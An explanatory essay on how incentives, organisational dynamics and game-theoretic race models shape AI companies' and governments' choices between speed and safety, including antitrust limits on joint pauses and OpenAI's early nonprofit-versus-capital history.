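# How incentives and organisational pressures shape what AI companies and governments do

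## The actors, their incentives and how organisations shape decisions

Companies and governments often act in ways that few of their members intended. Researchers who study organisations explain this partly through incentives, the rewards or penalties that make one choice more attractive than another. They also point to organisational imperatives, the things an organisation must do to survive or grow, whatever its members would prefer. In artificial intelligence (AI), both affect how quickly companies release more capable systems and how much testing and public control come first.

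### The actors and what they gain

Frontier AI companies, such as OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic (the maker of Claude) and Google, develop the most capable general-purpose AI models. Google can draw on its advertising profits, while OpenAI and Anthropic depend heavily on outside investors. All of them need paying customers and compete for a fairly small pool of skilled staff. Governments regulate these companies, buy from them, count on them for economic growth and treat them as assets in the rivalry with other states. Nearly everyone involved stands to gain from both speed and caution.

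| Actor | Gains from speed | Gains from caution |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI company | Customers, revenue and the capital to build the next model | Fewer accidents, lawsuits and lost contracts |
| Investors | A higher share price; for those who also sell chips or computing, more orders | Protection against a collapse in value |
| Customers | Better and cheaper tools | Products that work reliably and keep data private |
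| Staff | Pay in shares, status, interesting work | A clear conscience and a good name |
| Government as regulator | Less conflict with industry | Less blame after an accident |
| Government as customer | Early use of new capabilities | Systems that officials can control |
| Government as promoter of growth | Investment and jobs, ideally before the next election | Public trust in the technology |
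| Government as rival of other states | A military and economic lead | A lower risk of accidents and escalation |

Launching faster and preventing accidents bring benefits at different times and to different people. A company that launches faster receives the revenue within months. The benefit of an accident that never happened is spread across the public and doesn't appear in anyone's accounts.

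The financial incentives to develop AI quickly have become very large. According to Epoch AI's *An update on AI's most important number* (2026), the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) had risen from $30 billion to $105 billion in 2026 by August. Anthropic was losing money as it grew. *Anthropic unveils plans for largest stock market listing in history* (Collins, 2026) put its losses for the year at over $80 billion, alongside investments "that may seem irresponsibly large at first glance". In November Anthropic (2026) announced that it had raised about $119.5 billion from its first sale of shares to the public and a private sale to business partners. Google, Microsoft, the chip designer Nvidia and four other companies supplied $26.0 billion of that. Several of them sell chips or computing power, so they can gain from Anthropic's growth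 as suppliers as well as shareholders.

*The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026) cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that companies will spend more than $7 trillion on scaling AI over five years, and points out that the leading developers will have to earn a profit on that spending. They must keep offering better models to justify their valuations. They must also keep customers from moving to open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, often at lower cost. The result is a race in which each developer gains by moving faster, even if all would be better off moving slower. Game theorists have modelled such races formally.

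Investors do not always push in that direction. On 30 October 2026, the companies in the Nasdaq 100 share index lost more than $1 trillion in market value. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market*, traced the fall partly to alarm at AI spending, though a poor forecast from the chipmaker Intel also contributed.

A government's roles can also conflict. President Trump described the AI rivalry in a post that Mills quotes: "Whoever wins AI, WINS!" In February 2026 he said he had directed all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Nolan (2026) explains in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that Anthropic had refused to make its models available for every lawful use, including mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. As a customer, the government was penalising a kind of caution that it might have welcomed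 as a regulator.

### Concepts for explaining what organisations do

Economists call it a principal-agent problem when people acting for an owner, board or public gain by doing something other than what it wants. A head of sales whose bonus depends on this year's revenue may press for a launch that the board would have delayed if it had all the facts. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its share sale, describes an unusual attempt to manage this problem. The company is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. A trust whose members have no financial stake in the company generally elects and removes a majority of the directors. On most other matters, the seven co-founders control 50.1% of the votes. This arrangement reduces the share price's influence on the board,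 but it also adds another set of agents, because the trustees are supposed to look after the long-term interests of humanity, which has no way to pay or dismiss them.

An externality is a cost of a decision that falls on people other than the decision-maker. For example, when a company releases a model that helps criminals write malicious software, the victims bear the damage. According to Nolan, Anthropic told prospective investors that the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Victims and taxpayers will bear any losses that insurance and the company's own assets do not cover. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complains that the company wrote at such length for shareholders but said little about the risks to everyone else. The complaint is a little harsh, since Anthropic did mention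 "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". A prospectus is meant to inform buyers of shares, and no law requires a similar document for the public.

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. Over three rounds, the experts could see one another's reasoning and revise their answers. They judged AI users and the general public the most exposed to harm, and developers and governments the most responsible for preventing it. The researchers concluded that this mismatch produces misaligned incentives. The experts also gave competition among developers and states a mean severity of 3.49 out of 5, tied with dangerous AI capabilities for the highest rating. These results are expert opinion, and nobody has yet measured how often these harms occur.

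For governments, the political scientist Graham Allison supplied the standard tools. Allison (1968), in *Conceptual Models and the Cuban Missile Crisis*, began from the habit of treating a state as a single person with a single set of aims. Analysts ask why "the Soviet Union" put missiles in Cuba in 1962 and then look for a goal that would make the move sensible. Two scholars whom he discusses, Arnold Horelick and Myron Rush, rejected the theory that Moscow was merely probing American intentions, because the Soviets were also installing a costlier and more visible type of missile than a probe required. Allison called this way of reasoning the rational policy model and set two alternatives beside it:

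- In the organisational process model, large organisations produce an action by following their standard procedures. An agency does today what it had a routine for yesterday.
- In the bureaucratic politics model, policy results from bargaining between offices and officials with different interests and unequal power.

He illustrated the difference with chess. Someone who sees only the moves will assume that one player with a plan is making them. After a few games, they may suspect that several organisations are each moving their own pieces by routine, or that players with separate goals are bargaining over every turn. Bargaining would explain why black gives up a knight with no gain for its side as a whole, if the loss leaves the rook as chief guardian of the palace. The National War College's *Theories and Models of Decision Making* states more briefly that officials tend to "stand where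 they sit". A trade ministry responsible for exports and a defence ministry responsible for security will probably want different rules for the same AI model.

Allison did not claim to have a finished theory, and critics have pointed out its shortcomings. In *Understanding Decisionmaking, U.S. Foreign Policy, and the Cuban Missile Crisis*, Bernstein reviewed the 1999 edition of the book that grew out of this work and argued that it neither explained the missile crisis nor resolved some of the original conceptual problems. It is safer to use the models to generate questions, such as which office had a routine for this and who lost the argument, than to make predictions.

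In psychology, diffusion of responsibility is the weakening of each person's sense of duty when many people share a decision. For example, ten reviewers may each read a safety assessment less closely because nine others have a copy. Motivated reasoning is judging evidence less critically when it supports a conclusion that suits one's interests. An executive who has promised a launch date may sincerely find an ambiguous test result reassuring.

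In normalisation of deviance, an organisation comes to accept departures from its own safety standards as routine. The sociologist Diane Vaughan developed the concept from the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in January 1986, which Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* recounts. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, which built the booster rockets, advised against launching below 53°F because cold could affect the rubber seals between the booster segments. Their managers, under pressure from the space agency NASA, overruled them. The shuttle launched at 36°F, and all seven crew members died.

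Engineers had repeatedly fixed the seals, the shuttle had kept returning safely, and NASA had come to see the flaw as an acceptable risk. In a passage in Times Higher Education's *Risk in the rules*, Vaughan wrote that engineers and managers together arrived at a view that let them carry on "as if nothing was wrong", even as they kept receiving evidence that something was. An AI company would be following the same pattern if it released one model before finishing a safety test, saw no harm come of it, and planned the next release on the assumption that the test could wait.

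Someone who thinks an organisation is going wrong can leave or stay and object. The economist Albert Hirschman called these options exit and voice, and in his scheme loyalty makes exit harder. Four years after his book *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, Hirschman (1974) revisited the scheme in a paper of the same name and decided that he had been too timid about voice. Customers who dislike the taste of a food stop buying it, but they complain if it endangers health. He argued that some people experience protest as a benefit in itself when the public interest is at stake. Others stay silent because they expect someone else to make the effort, which looks like apathy from outside. People can also use one option after the other. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 over safety concerns and, as Mills reports, has since accepted invitations to speak to current employees about his research.

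### Four routes from the organisation to the individual

These concepts describe institutions, but individuals write the code and sign the approvals. An organisation can shape their choices in at least four ways.

Organisations shape decisions partly through selection effects, which are changes in an organisation's outlook caused by who joins, who is promoted and who leaves. Suppose four members of a ten-person team favour delaying a product, and three of those four resign. Support for delay drops from 40% to about 14%, even though nobody has changed their mind.

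Organisations also shape decisions through the information that reaches the people making them. *The Challenger Launch Decision* (2005), PSNet's summary of Vaughan's book, describes knowledge scattered across secretive silos and a culture in which staff minimised or explained away unwelcome test results. AI companies face a newer version of this problem. Anthropic's models now write much of its code and increasingly carry out its research, including safety research, and Nolan reports that the company has warned investors it could lose sight of parts of its own operations as a result.

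Rewards are the most familiar way that incentives shape decisions and the easiest to oversimplify, because generous people can have much the same interest in growth as selfish ones. According to Inquisitr's *Anthropic IPO raises record $81 billion at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026), Anthropic's co-founders plan to donate 80% of their equity, a pledge worth $112 billion at the offering price. That is fair evidence against simple greed. But a founder who plans to give the money away still has more to give when the share price rises, and the company still has to raise capital.

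The last route is dividing a decision among many people. Before the Challenger launch, engineers gave advice, their managers overruled it and NASA gave the go-ahead. In an AI company, one team may train a model, another test it and a third summarise the tests for the executive who approves the release. Everyone can do their own job properly without anyone asking whether the result is safe overall. Vaughan describes such mistakes as "socially organized and systematically produced".

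### Rival explanations and two ways to test them

An institution may move fast because of its incentives, or because its leaders sincerely believe that speed is right. They may expect large benefits or fear that a less careful rival will get there first. Akshay Krishnaswamy, chief architect at the software company Palantir, told Mills that "human willpower" can work out how to scale the models safely. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%, and on the day his company listed he spoke of the need to be "obsessed with safety". His choice to build the technology anyway is equally consistent with a considered judgement that careful developers should lead and with motivated reasoning, and Amodei himself might not be able to tell which it is.

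Error is a simpler explanation. People misread data or run out of time. But honest mistakes should hold some products back too long and release others too early. If nearly all the mistakes help products launch on schedule, incentives again become a plausible explanation.

People may also act in bad faith, knowing that they are breaking their word or endangering others and hiding it. Vaughan expected to find "amoral, calculating managers" after reading the official report on Challenger, but she found in the archives that NASA had consistently followed a clear decision procedure. Her experience is a warning against inferring motive from outcome, although it hardly shows that bad faith is rare elsewhere. Establishing bad faith takes evidence of what people knew at the time.

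One way to study the effect of incentives is to compare how the same people act before and after their incentives change. Hirschman describes large American universities that owned company shares. Wall Street's rule was that an investor who disliked the management should sell. Around 1970, campaigners, students and faculty began to press the universities over matters such as pollution and racial discrimination, and the universities generally kept their shares and took a more active part in shareholder meetings. This suggests that the new pressure changed how they acted. The evidence is limited because other things usually change at the same time. Concern about pollution was growing everywhere, so university officials may have changed their own minds. Anthropic's listing allows a similar comparison. The company had sold shares privately to outside investors for years, but since November 2026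 the same founders have run it with a share price that the public sets every trading day. Its models are also growing more capable over the same period, which complicates the comparison.

The other comparison is between different people under the same incentives. NASA lost a second shuttle, Columbia, in 2003, seventeen years after Challenger, and the investigating board, which included Vaughan, reached findings similar to those of her earlier study. When the same failure recurs after so long, the organisation's arrangements are a more likely cause than the character of particular managers. Spending on AI shows a similar pattern. Amazon, Alphabet (Google's parent), Microsoft, Meta and SpaceX have very different leaders and core businesses, yet Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that together they expect to invest as much as $828 billion in 2026. In the third quarter, all but Microsoft spent more on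 capital investment than their operations generated in cash. Shared competitive pressure would explain the similarity, but so would a sincere shared belief that AI will be profitable. The way leaders are selected also makes the cause harder to identify, because boards and investors seldom put someone who doubts the value of speed in charge of such a company.

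## What models of an AI race predict

A formal race model gives each company a few possible choices and a payoff for every combination of the companies' choices. Game theorists look for an equilibrium, a set of choices in which no company can gain by changing only its own. Such models leave out most of what goes on inside a real company, but they are useful for showing how companies can bring about an outcome they all dislike, and what might stop them.

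### A race between two companies

Suppose two companies are building similar AI systems, and each can be careful or fast. (The numbers are invented.) The market is worth 100. If both companies make the same choice, they split it equally. If only one goes fast, it gets 80 and the other gets 20. The risk of a disaster is 1% if both are careful, 5% if one is fast and 10% if both are fast. If a disaster happens, each company loses L, whoever caused it.

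If L is 200 and both companies are careful, each expects 50 minus 1% of 200, which is 48. A company that goes fast alone expects 80 − 10 = 70, and its careful rival expects 20 − 10 = 10. If both go fast, each expects 50 − 20 = 30.

| | B is careful | B is fast |
|---|---|---|
| A is careful | 48 each | A gets 10, B gets 70 |
| A is fast | A gets 70, B gets 10 | 30 each |

Going fast is better for company A whatever B does. It brings A 70 instead of 48 if B is careful, and 30 instead of 10 if B is fast. The same is true for B, so both go fast and get 30 each, when they could have had 48 each by being careful. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) uses that term for the industry's position. A forum post, *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, disputes the term, which fits this example only while L is below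 600.

A company that goes fast against a careful rival wins an extra 30 of the market but adds four percentage points of risk, so being careful is better when 4% of L is more than 30, which means L above 750. Against a fast rival, going fast wins the same 30 but adds five points of risk, so the threshold falls to 600. Being careful is therefore the best choice whatever the rival does only when L is above 750. When L is between 600 and 750, each company does best by doing the opposite of the other. At L = 700, for example, a company facing a careful rival expects 45 if it goes fast and 43 if it is careful. Facing a fast rival, it expects to lose 20 if it goes fast and 15 if it is careful. Each company would therefore like to convince the other that it will never slow down.

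L includes only what the company itself loses. Courts can raise it by making companies pay for the harm they do to others, but a company worth 300 cannot pay 750, which is seven and a half times the value of the whole market. For that company, L cannot exceed 300, and the victims bear the rest. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, point out that a company that can lose no more than it is able to pay may give too little weight to the worst risks. Insurance could raise the limit, but only as far as insurers can pay.

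The threshold also depends on who bears the loss. If a company that goes fast alone has to cover its careful rival's loss as well as its own, the threshold drops from 750 to about 333. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models the opposite extreme, a catastrophe that harms every player equally whoever wins. The loss cancels out when a company compares leading with following, so only the prize affects its choice. Liability can restore a difference in losses between the two options if it falls on the company that took the risk.

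A fine for going fast, charged before any disaster, could be much smaller. At L = 200, going fast is worth an extra 22 against a careful rival and 20 against a fast one, so a fine of just over 22 would make both companies careful if fast companies were certain to be fined. If inspectors caught only half of the fast companies, the fine would have to be above 44, which a working company could still pay.

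### When each team chooses its own level of safety

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, replaced the choice between careful and fast with a sliding scale. Their model has four variables:

- n, the number of teams racing to build the first powerful AI.
- c, a team's capability, which chance sets somewhere between 0 and a maximum µ. When µ is large, skill decides the race and skimping on safety gains little.
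- s, the level of safety a team chooses, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
- e, enmity, from 0 (a team doesn't mind who wins) to 1 (a rival's success is as bad as a disaster).

The team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e.

Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Beating a rival is worth e if the AI works, which has probability s, so the expected gain from the cut is εse/µ. The cut also raises the risk of disaster by ε if the team wins, which happens one time in n, so the expected loss is ε/n. The gain and loss balance when s = µ/(en). The probability of disaster is then 1 − µ/(en), or zero if µ is at least en.

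With µ = 1 and full enmity, the formula gives a 50% risk for two teams and 80% for five. Halving enmity cuts the risk to zero for two teams and to 60% for five. Extra teams add danger because each team is less likely to win, so its own shortcuts are less likely to matter, while the advantage of taking a shortcut stays the same. Nobody has measured µ or e for real companies, so the direction of these effects deserves more attention than the percentages.

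More information also raises the risk, which surprised Armstrong and colleagues. If the same two teams can see each other's capabilities, the risk of disaster rises from 50% to 67%. The leader can be only as careful as its lead allows. At full enmity, a lead of 0.2 allows a safety level of 0.2, which leaves an 80% chance of disaster. Extra teams make the race safer, however, if each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal. Only weak teams then take risks, and a weak team seldom wins against a large field.

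Sharing the prize has much the same effect as lowering enmity. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* applies the model to companies that agree in advance to share an enormous profit. When no company has a clear lead, such an agreement can in theory produce full safety and leave every company better off on average.

### Rivals who can watch and respond

In Armstrong's model, teams choose once and cannot react. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any moment while safety knowledge improves at a steady rate. Once the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety knowledge, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. That risk grows or stays the same as the leading firm gets further ahead of safety knowledge.

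The result depends on how dangerous it is to get ahead. The firms race when the danger is low. When it is high, racing is no longer an equilibrium, and the leader pauses to let safety catch up, even without a government order. In the middle range either pattern can last, so two pairs of firms with identical finances could behave differently depending on what each firm expects its rival to do.

Fudenberg and Koh, by contrast, find that firms have a harder time keeping up a slower pace when they can hide their internal models until release, because a firm that cheats can build a larger lead before its rival responds. Secrecy protected Armstrong's teams only because they could not respond to one another. Real developers watch one another all the time, so the newer model is probably the better guide on this point. It is less realistic in assuming that safety knowledge grows at the same rate however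 much firms spend on it.

Askell and colleagues, all three then at OpenAI, asked more generally what makes a company likely to be careful when it expects others to be. They identified five factors, which correspond to parts of the two-company example:

- High trust: each company thinks the other will probably be careful.
- Shared upside: both gain a lot when both are careful (the 48).
- Low exposure: a careful company loses little if its rival races (the 10).
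- Low advantage: racing against a careful rival brings little extra (the 70).
- Shared downside: both do badly if both race (the 30).

With the payoffs in the table, trust alone is not enough, because a company that is certain its rival will be careful still earns more by going fast. But suppose customers desert a company when it is the only reckless one, reducing its payoff from 70 to 40. Care is then the better choice for a company that thinks its rival is more than about 71% likely to be careful, and evidence about the rival's intentions becomes valuable. Askell and colleagues expect trust to lead to more trust, and distrust to more distrust. They also think that one-off games like this one make cooperation look too difficult, since companies that meet repeatedly can reward restraint and punish cheating. This argument is weaker if AI advances so fast that there is no second round.

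An experiment with human players is consistent with this. In the game, as restated in *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), a safe choice moves a player one step forward at a cost, while an unsafe choice moves the player one and a half steps and raises the risk of a setback. The race ends after a hidden number of rounds, and the leader takes the prize. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that players responded to their opponent's last move and chose the unsafe option more often when they were behind. These were individuals playing a game, and a company with a board and a legal department might react more slowly.

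### Rewards and punishments

In evolutionary models, companies copy whatever seems to be working for others rather than calculating an equilibrium, and the modeller observes which behaviour spreads. *Both eyes open* (Bova et al., 2024) builds on a 2020 evolutionary model by Han and colleagues, in which a company that ignores safety develops faster and usually wins the prize, but may suffer a disaster that wipes out its winnings.

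Han and colleagues found a "dilemma zone", where companies would do better as a group if all were safe, but unsafe behaviour spreads anyway. If ignoring safety makes a company one and a half times as fast and the prize is large, the zone covers disaster risks from about 33% to about 78%. Above 78%, companies learn to be safe without outside help. Below 33%, forcing them to be safe leaves them worse off as a group, which the researchers call overregulation. That calculation counts only the companies' own payoffs, and safety rules would be worthwhile at much lower risks if it also counted harm to the public.

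Bova et al. added auditors to a model of the AI race, who punish any unsafe company they catch by making it slow down. Good auditing costs more than it earns, so the government has to reward it, but officials can't easily tell a good auditor from a poor one. Paying auditors for each violation they find doesn't work for long, because once good auditors have deterred companies from being unsafe, they find no violations, earn nothing and stop investing in better tests. Bova et al. recommend paying auditors unless evidence emerges that they missed something they should have caught. The government would need enough expertise to find that evidence. The rewards also worked less well when the researchers reduced the market from 50 AI companies to about ten, and only a handful of companies compete at the frontier.

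### More companies and more danger

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) presents that year's most prominent model of an AI race. In the model, firms race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of mental tasks. Each firm divides limited resources between speed and safety. As more firms enter, the industry as a whole shifts resources towards speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in catastrophe.

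When the number of competing firms exceeds a critical level, they keep racing even though each expects AGI to do it more harm than good. Dziuda explains in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had raced, so it may as well try to win. More money per firm always brings AGI closer. With few competitors, it also makes AGI safer, because firms can afford more of both speed and safety, but with many competitors it makes AGI more dangerous. Restricting computing power could therefore backfire in a market with few firms.

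This seems to contradict Fudenberg and Koh, who found that great danger stops a race. Whether it does depends largely on how much one firm can reduce the danger by holding back. In a two-firm race, a leader that pauses reduces it considerably, but a firm that drops out of a crowded race gives up its chance of the prize and leaves the world almost as dangerous as before.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) tries to separate two reasons for racing: labs compete for commercial leadership, and each lab bears only part of the danger that its speed creates. The model covers the period between AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and AI that outperforms human scientists in every field. In the model, three racing labs get through this period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common limit on how much computing power each lab puts into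 capability research, they take 69 months and the chance falls to 4.1%. Competition for leadership accounts for 65% of the difference in risk, averaged over the two orders in which the causes can be removed.

These figures illustrate a scenario and are not forecasts. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, then set the strength of the contest so that labs would race at that speed. With a starting risk of 25%, the contest's share falls to 44%.

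The two models also differ on what one company can achieve alone. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that if a firm credibly commits to caution, its competitors should slow down too. In Gan's model, competitors slow down only partly, and the industry gets much less protection than it would from a rule that binds everyone. In 2026, Anthropic gave a similar reason for withdrawing its own promise to pause. Gan also considers the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary safety commitments that six technology companies signed in September 2026. The accord provides for audits but sets no limit on speed, so in the model every lab still gains as much as before by going faster.

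### How realistic are the assumptions?

In most of these models, whoever finishes first gets a much larger reward. Askell and colleagues doubt this always holds. A later entrant can copy the leader's research, learn from its mistakes and wait until the regulations are clear. The race may also have no finishing line, so that companies compete indefinitely to stay ahead. In the two-company example, if the fast company takes 60 of the market instead of 80, the liability threshold falls from 750 to 250. Companies may still race for a prize that doesn't exist if their leaders believe in it. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) describes the leading developers as rational actors who think winning would amount to deciding humanity's fate.

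The models also tend to assume that safety work slows a company down, but it often improves the product. Customers want an AI system that follows instructions and keeps their data private, and much of the research that achieves this is also safety research. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* concludes that fierce competition should lead to considerable investment in safety for many types of accident. This is a serious objection to the simplest models, because a company can win customers by being careful.

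The argument is weakest for the risks that race models are mainly about. Customers notice when a model deletes their files, but they cannot easily tell whether it would help someone build a weapon, and most of the harm from that would fall on other people. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* cites reports of leading companies rushing their tests for dangerous capabilities as evidence that these companies neglect catastrophic risks. Askell and colleagues ask why drug companies, which also profit from being early, don't race to the bottom on safety. They think the most plausible answer is that regulation, lawsuits and customers already make drug companies pay for more of the harm they cause.

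Slowing AI development does not necessarily reduce risk. Gan shows that if the danger came only from having powerful systems in use, and safety knowledge grew at the same rate regardless of the speed of development, a slowdown would only prolong exposure to that danger. Delay helps in Gan's main scenario because labs learn enough in the extra time to outweigh the longer exposure.

Finally, the models treat each company as a single decision-maker. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) treats the United States and China the same way. Allison's objection to treating a state as one person also applies to companies, as does the principal-agent problem. If a disaster loses a company 750, the executive who approved the launch may lose only a job and some shares, so for that executive L may be far too small to encourage caution. Staff can also make a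 company more cautious, because many of them care about the effects of their work. Askell and colleagues assume that companies are driven purely by profit in order to study a bad case, but say they find the assumption implausible. They also warn that it could be self-fulfilling, because companies that expect only greed from their rivals have little reason to trust them.

### Legal limits on agreeing to slow down

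Several of these models suggest that companies should make an agreement, but that could be illegal in the United States. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the country's main competition statute, prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits against its harms, but they condemn a few kinds automatically, including agreements between competitors to restrict output. A joint pause in developing and releasing AI models looks very much like an agreement to restrict output.

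Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, assessed four versions of a pause that two other researchers, Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, had proposed:

| Version | How it works | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pause | Each company decides for itself, under public pressure | Low, because the companies have agreed nothing |
| Pausing agreement | Companies sign a contract to stop work when a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities | High |
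| Shared auditor | Each company signs separately with the same auditor, whose findings about one can oblige the others to pause | Uncertain, but easier to defend than a direct agreement |
| Legal requirement | A law or regulation orders the pause | None |

Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, notes that firm commitments, verification and penalties for cheating make a pause credible but also help a plaintiff prove that an agreement exists. The pause agreements most likely to work are therefore among the legally riskiest. Arguing that an agreement is needed for safety may not help. The Supreme Court rejected that defence from an association of engineers, which had banned competitive bidding on the ground that cheap engineering was dangerous, and called the argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". A court might decide differently about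 AI, because the possible harm is much greater and falls largely on outsiders. A company's lawyers would still have to consider the risk of years of litigation and triple damages.

The issue reached the courts in September 2026. Huamani (2026) reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* that four subscribers sued the companies after Dario Amodei of Anthropic published an essay urging the industry to slow down together and leaders of the other three publicly agreed on the same day. The subscribers accept that each company may slow down by itself, but they object to an agreement that they believe would make their subscriptions less valuable. The case may depend largely on whether the public statements amounted to an agreement, since courts have refused to treat rivals' unspoken coordination as a violation.

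AI companies then asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption. The Trump administration called the request "moat-digging", or building a barrier against competitors, according to the headline of Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson questioned the companies' sincerity, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, described the request as a ruse. Their suspicion is reasonable, because a cartel would also want permission to produce less. But self-interest doesn't prove that the proposal is harmful. Bueno de Mesquita points out that firms may favour common rules because they relieve the pressure to sacrifice safety. The same rule could protect both the public and the companies' profits,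 so its conditions matter more than the companies' motives.

The companies may not need a broad antitrust exemption for much of their joint safety work. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, the lawyer Evan Miller argues that existing law already offers several routes, with different degrees of protection and oversight. A binding pause is harder to fit into these routes. Felstead's cleanest solution is a statute requiring developers to stop when a model reaches a specified capability level, because obeying the law is not a conspiracy. Felstead also considers it the least likely solution in the near term, and it would leave open whether China would slow down.

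## OpenAI: control by a nonprofit and the need for capital

A company can also try to limit the pressure to race by choosing who controls it. OpenAI's founders did this in 2015, when they set up their laboratory as a nonprofit with no shareholders. Within two years they concluded that they would need billions of dollars, and most people with that much money wanted a return on it. Since then OpenAI has repeatedly changed its legal structure to let investors in while leaving a nonprofit's board in charge.

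### A laboratory without shareholders

In May 2015, Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, emailed Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX. Altman wrote that people would almost certainly develop AI whatever anyone did, so it would be good if someone other than Google developed it first (*OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*). This is a version of the replaceability argument, which holds that refusing to do harmful work achieves little because someone else would do it.

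By November, Altman was planning bylaws that would require the board's approval to release any technology that might endanger humanity. Musk wasn't sure about the structure. In an email that OpenAI (2024) later published, he warned that paying people a nonprofit salary plus Y Combinator stock would muddy their incentives, and suggested an ordinary company with a nonprofit alongside it.

The founders set up OpenAI as a Delaware nonprofit whose mission is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. A charity has no owners who can hold its directors to the mission, so Delaware law gives that job to the state's attorney general. *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (Delaware Department of Justice, 2025) describes the beneficiaries the attorney general represents in OpenAI's case as "all of humanity". Donations were modest by later standards. OpenAI counted less than $45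 million from Musk and more than $90 million from all other donors (Fortune, 2024).

### The argument over money

In June 2017, Ilya Sutskever, the co-founder who led OpenAI's research, told Musk that 95% of progress came from running big experiments quickly. A laboratory now needed 10 to 100 times as much computing power as before to compete. OpenAI had about 600 GPUs, the chips used to train AI models, and Sutskever estimated that Google's main AI research group had around 100,000. He wanted 5,000 GPUs as soon as possible, which would cost about $12 million to buy and $5–6 million to run for a year. Spending would then have to grow exponentially, although he thought less than $10 billion of hardware might be enough to build AGI.

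The billions were therefore a forecast of what OpenAI would need later. Greg Brockman, another co-founder, wrote in his private journal that November that OpenAI needed at most $150 million for 2018 and that "right now more dollars wouldn't make us move faster". Even if the founders were right that costs would rise that far, they had time to look for alternatives.

Musk agreed that summer that a nonprofit might no longer be the right form, and the founders spent about six weeks negotiating a for-profit company. He wanted to be chief executive, hold a majority of the shares and initially control the board, though he said his control over the board would fade quickly as it grew. On 20 September, Sutskever and Brockman told him that the plan could leave one person with absolute control of AGI. They also admitted that they had not objected to his control earlier because they had let "the idea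 of financial return 2–3 years down the line" drive their decisions. Musk replied that he would stop funding OpenAI until they committed to staying. Altman wrote that he was still enthusiastic about the nonprofit.

This admission is unusually good evidence of motivated reasoning because Sutskever and Brockman wrote it at the time, it reflected poorly on them, and it concerned a specific decision. It also shows that people can notice how money affects their judgement and correct for it.

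Brockman's journal is harder to interpret. Musk's lawyers obtained it for the lawsuit he brought in 2024. Fortune (2026) quotes a September 2017 entry in which Brockman asked himself, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" In November he wrote that he and his colleagues "cannot say that we are committed to the non-profit", because that would turn out to be a lie if they formed a for-profit company three months later. Musk's lawyers presented this as evidence of deceit.

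OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026) published longer extracts and gave a different reading, in which Musk was asking Brockman and Sutskever to commit to the nonprofit on his terms and Brockman was explaining why they could not honestly do so. The next lines support this, because in them Brockman drafted a statement that set out their concerns openly. But he also wrote that Musk could correctly say that "we weren't honest with him in the end" about wanting a for-profit company without him, and that turning the nonprofit into such a company would be "pretty morally bankrupt".

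Accounts differ on what the founders told Musk. According to Fortune, Brockman and Altman assured him at a meeting on 6 November that OpenAI would stay a nonprofit. Brockman testified that he never made that commitment (Yuan, 2026, *Personal diary of OpenAI's Brockman revealed to US jury in Musk lawsuit*). His journal shows that his first choice at the time was a for-profit company with suitable controls. His second was a well-funded nonprofit, and failing both, he wanted to leave and start again. Wealth, independence from Musk and the mission were all reasons to prefer his first choice, so the journal cannot show which mattered most.

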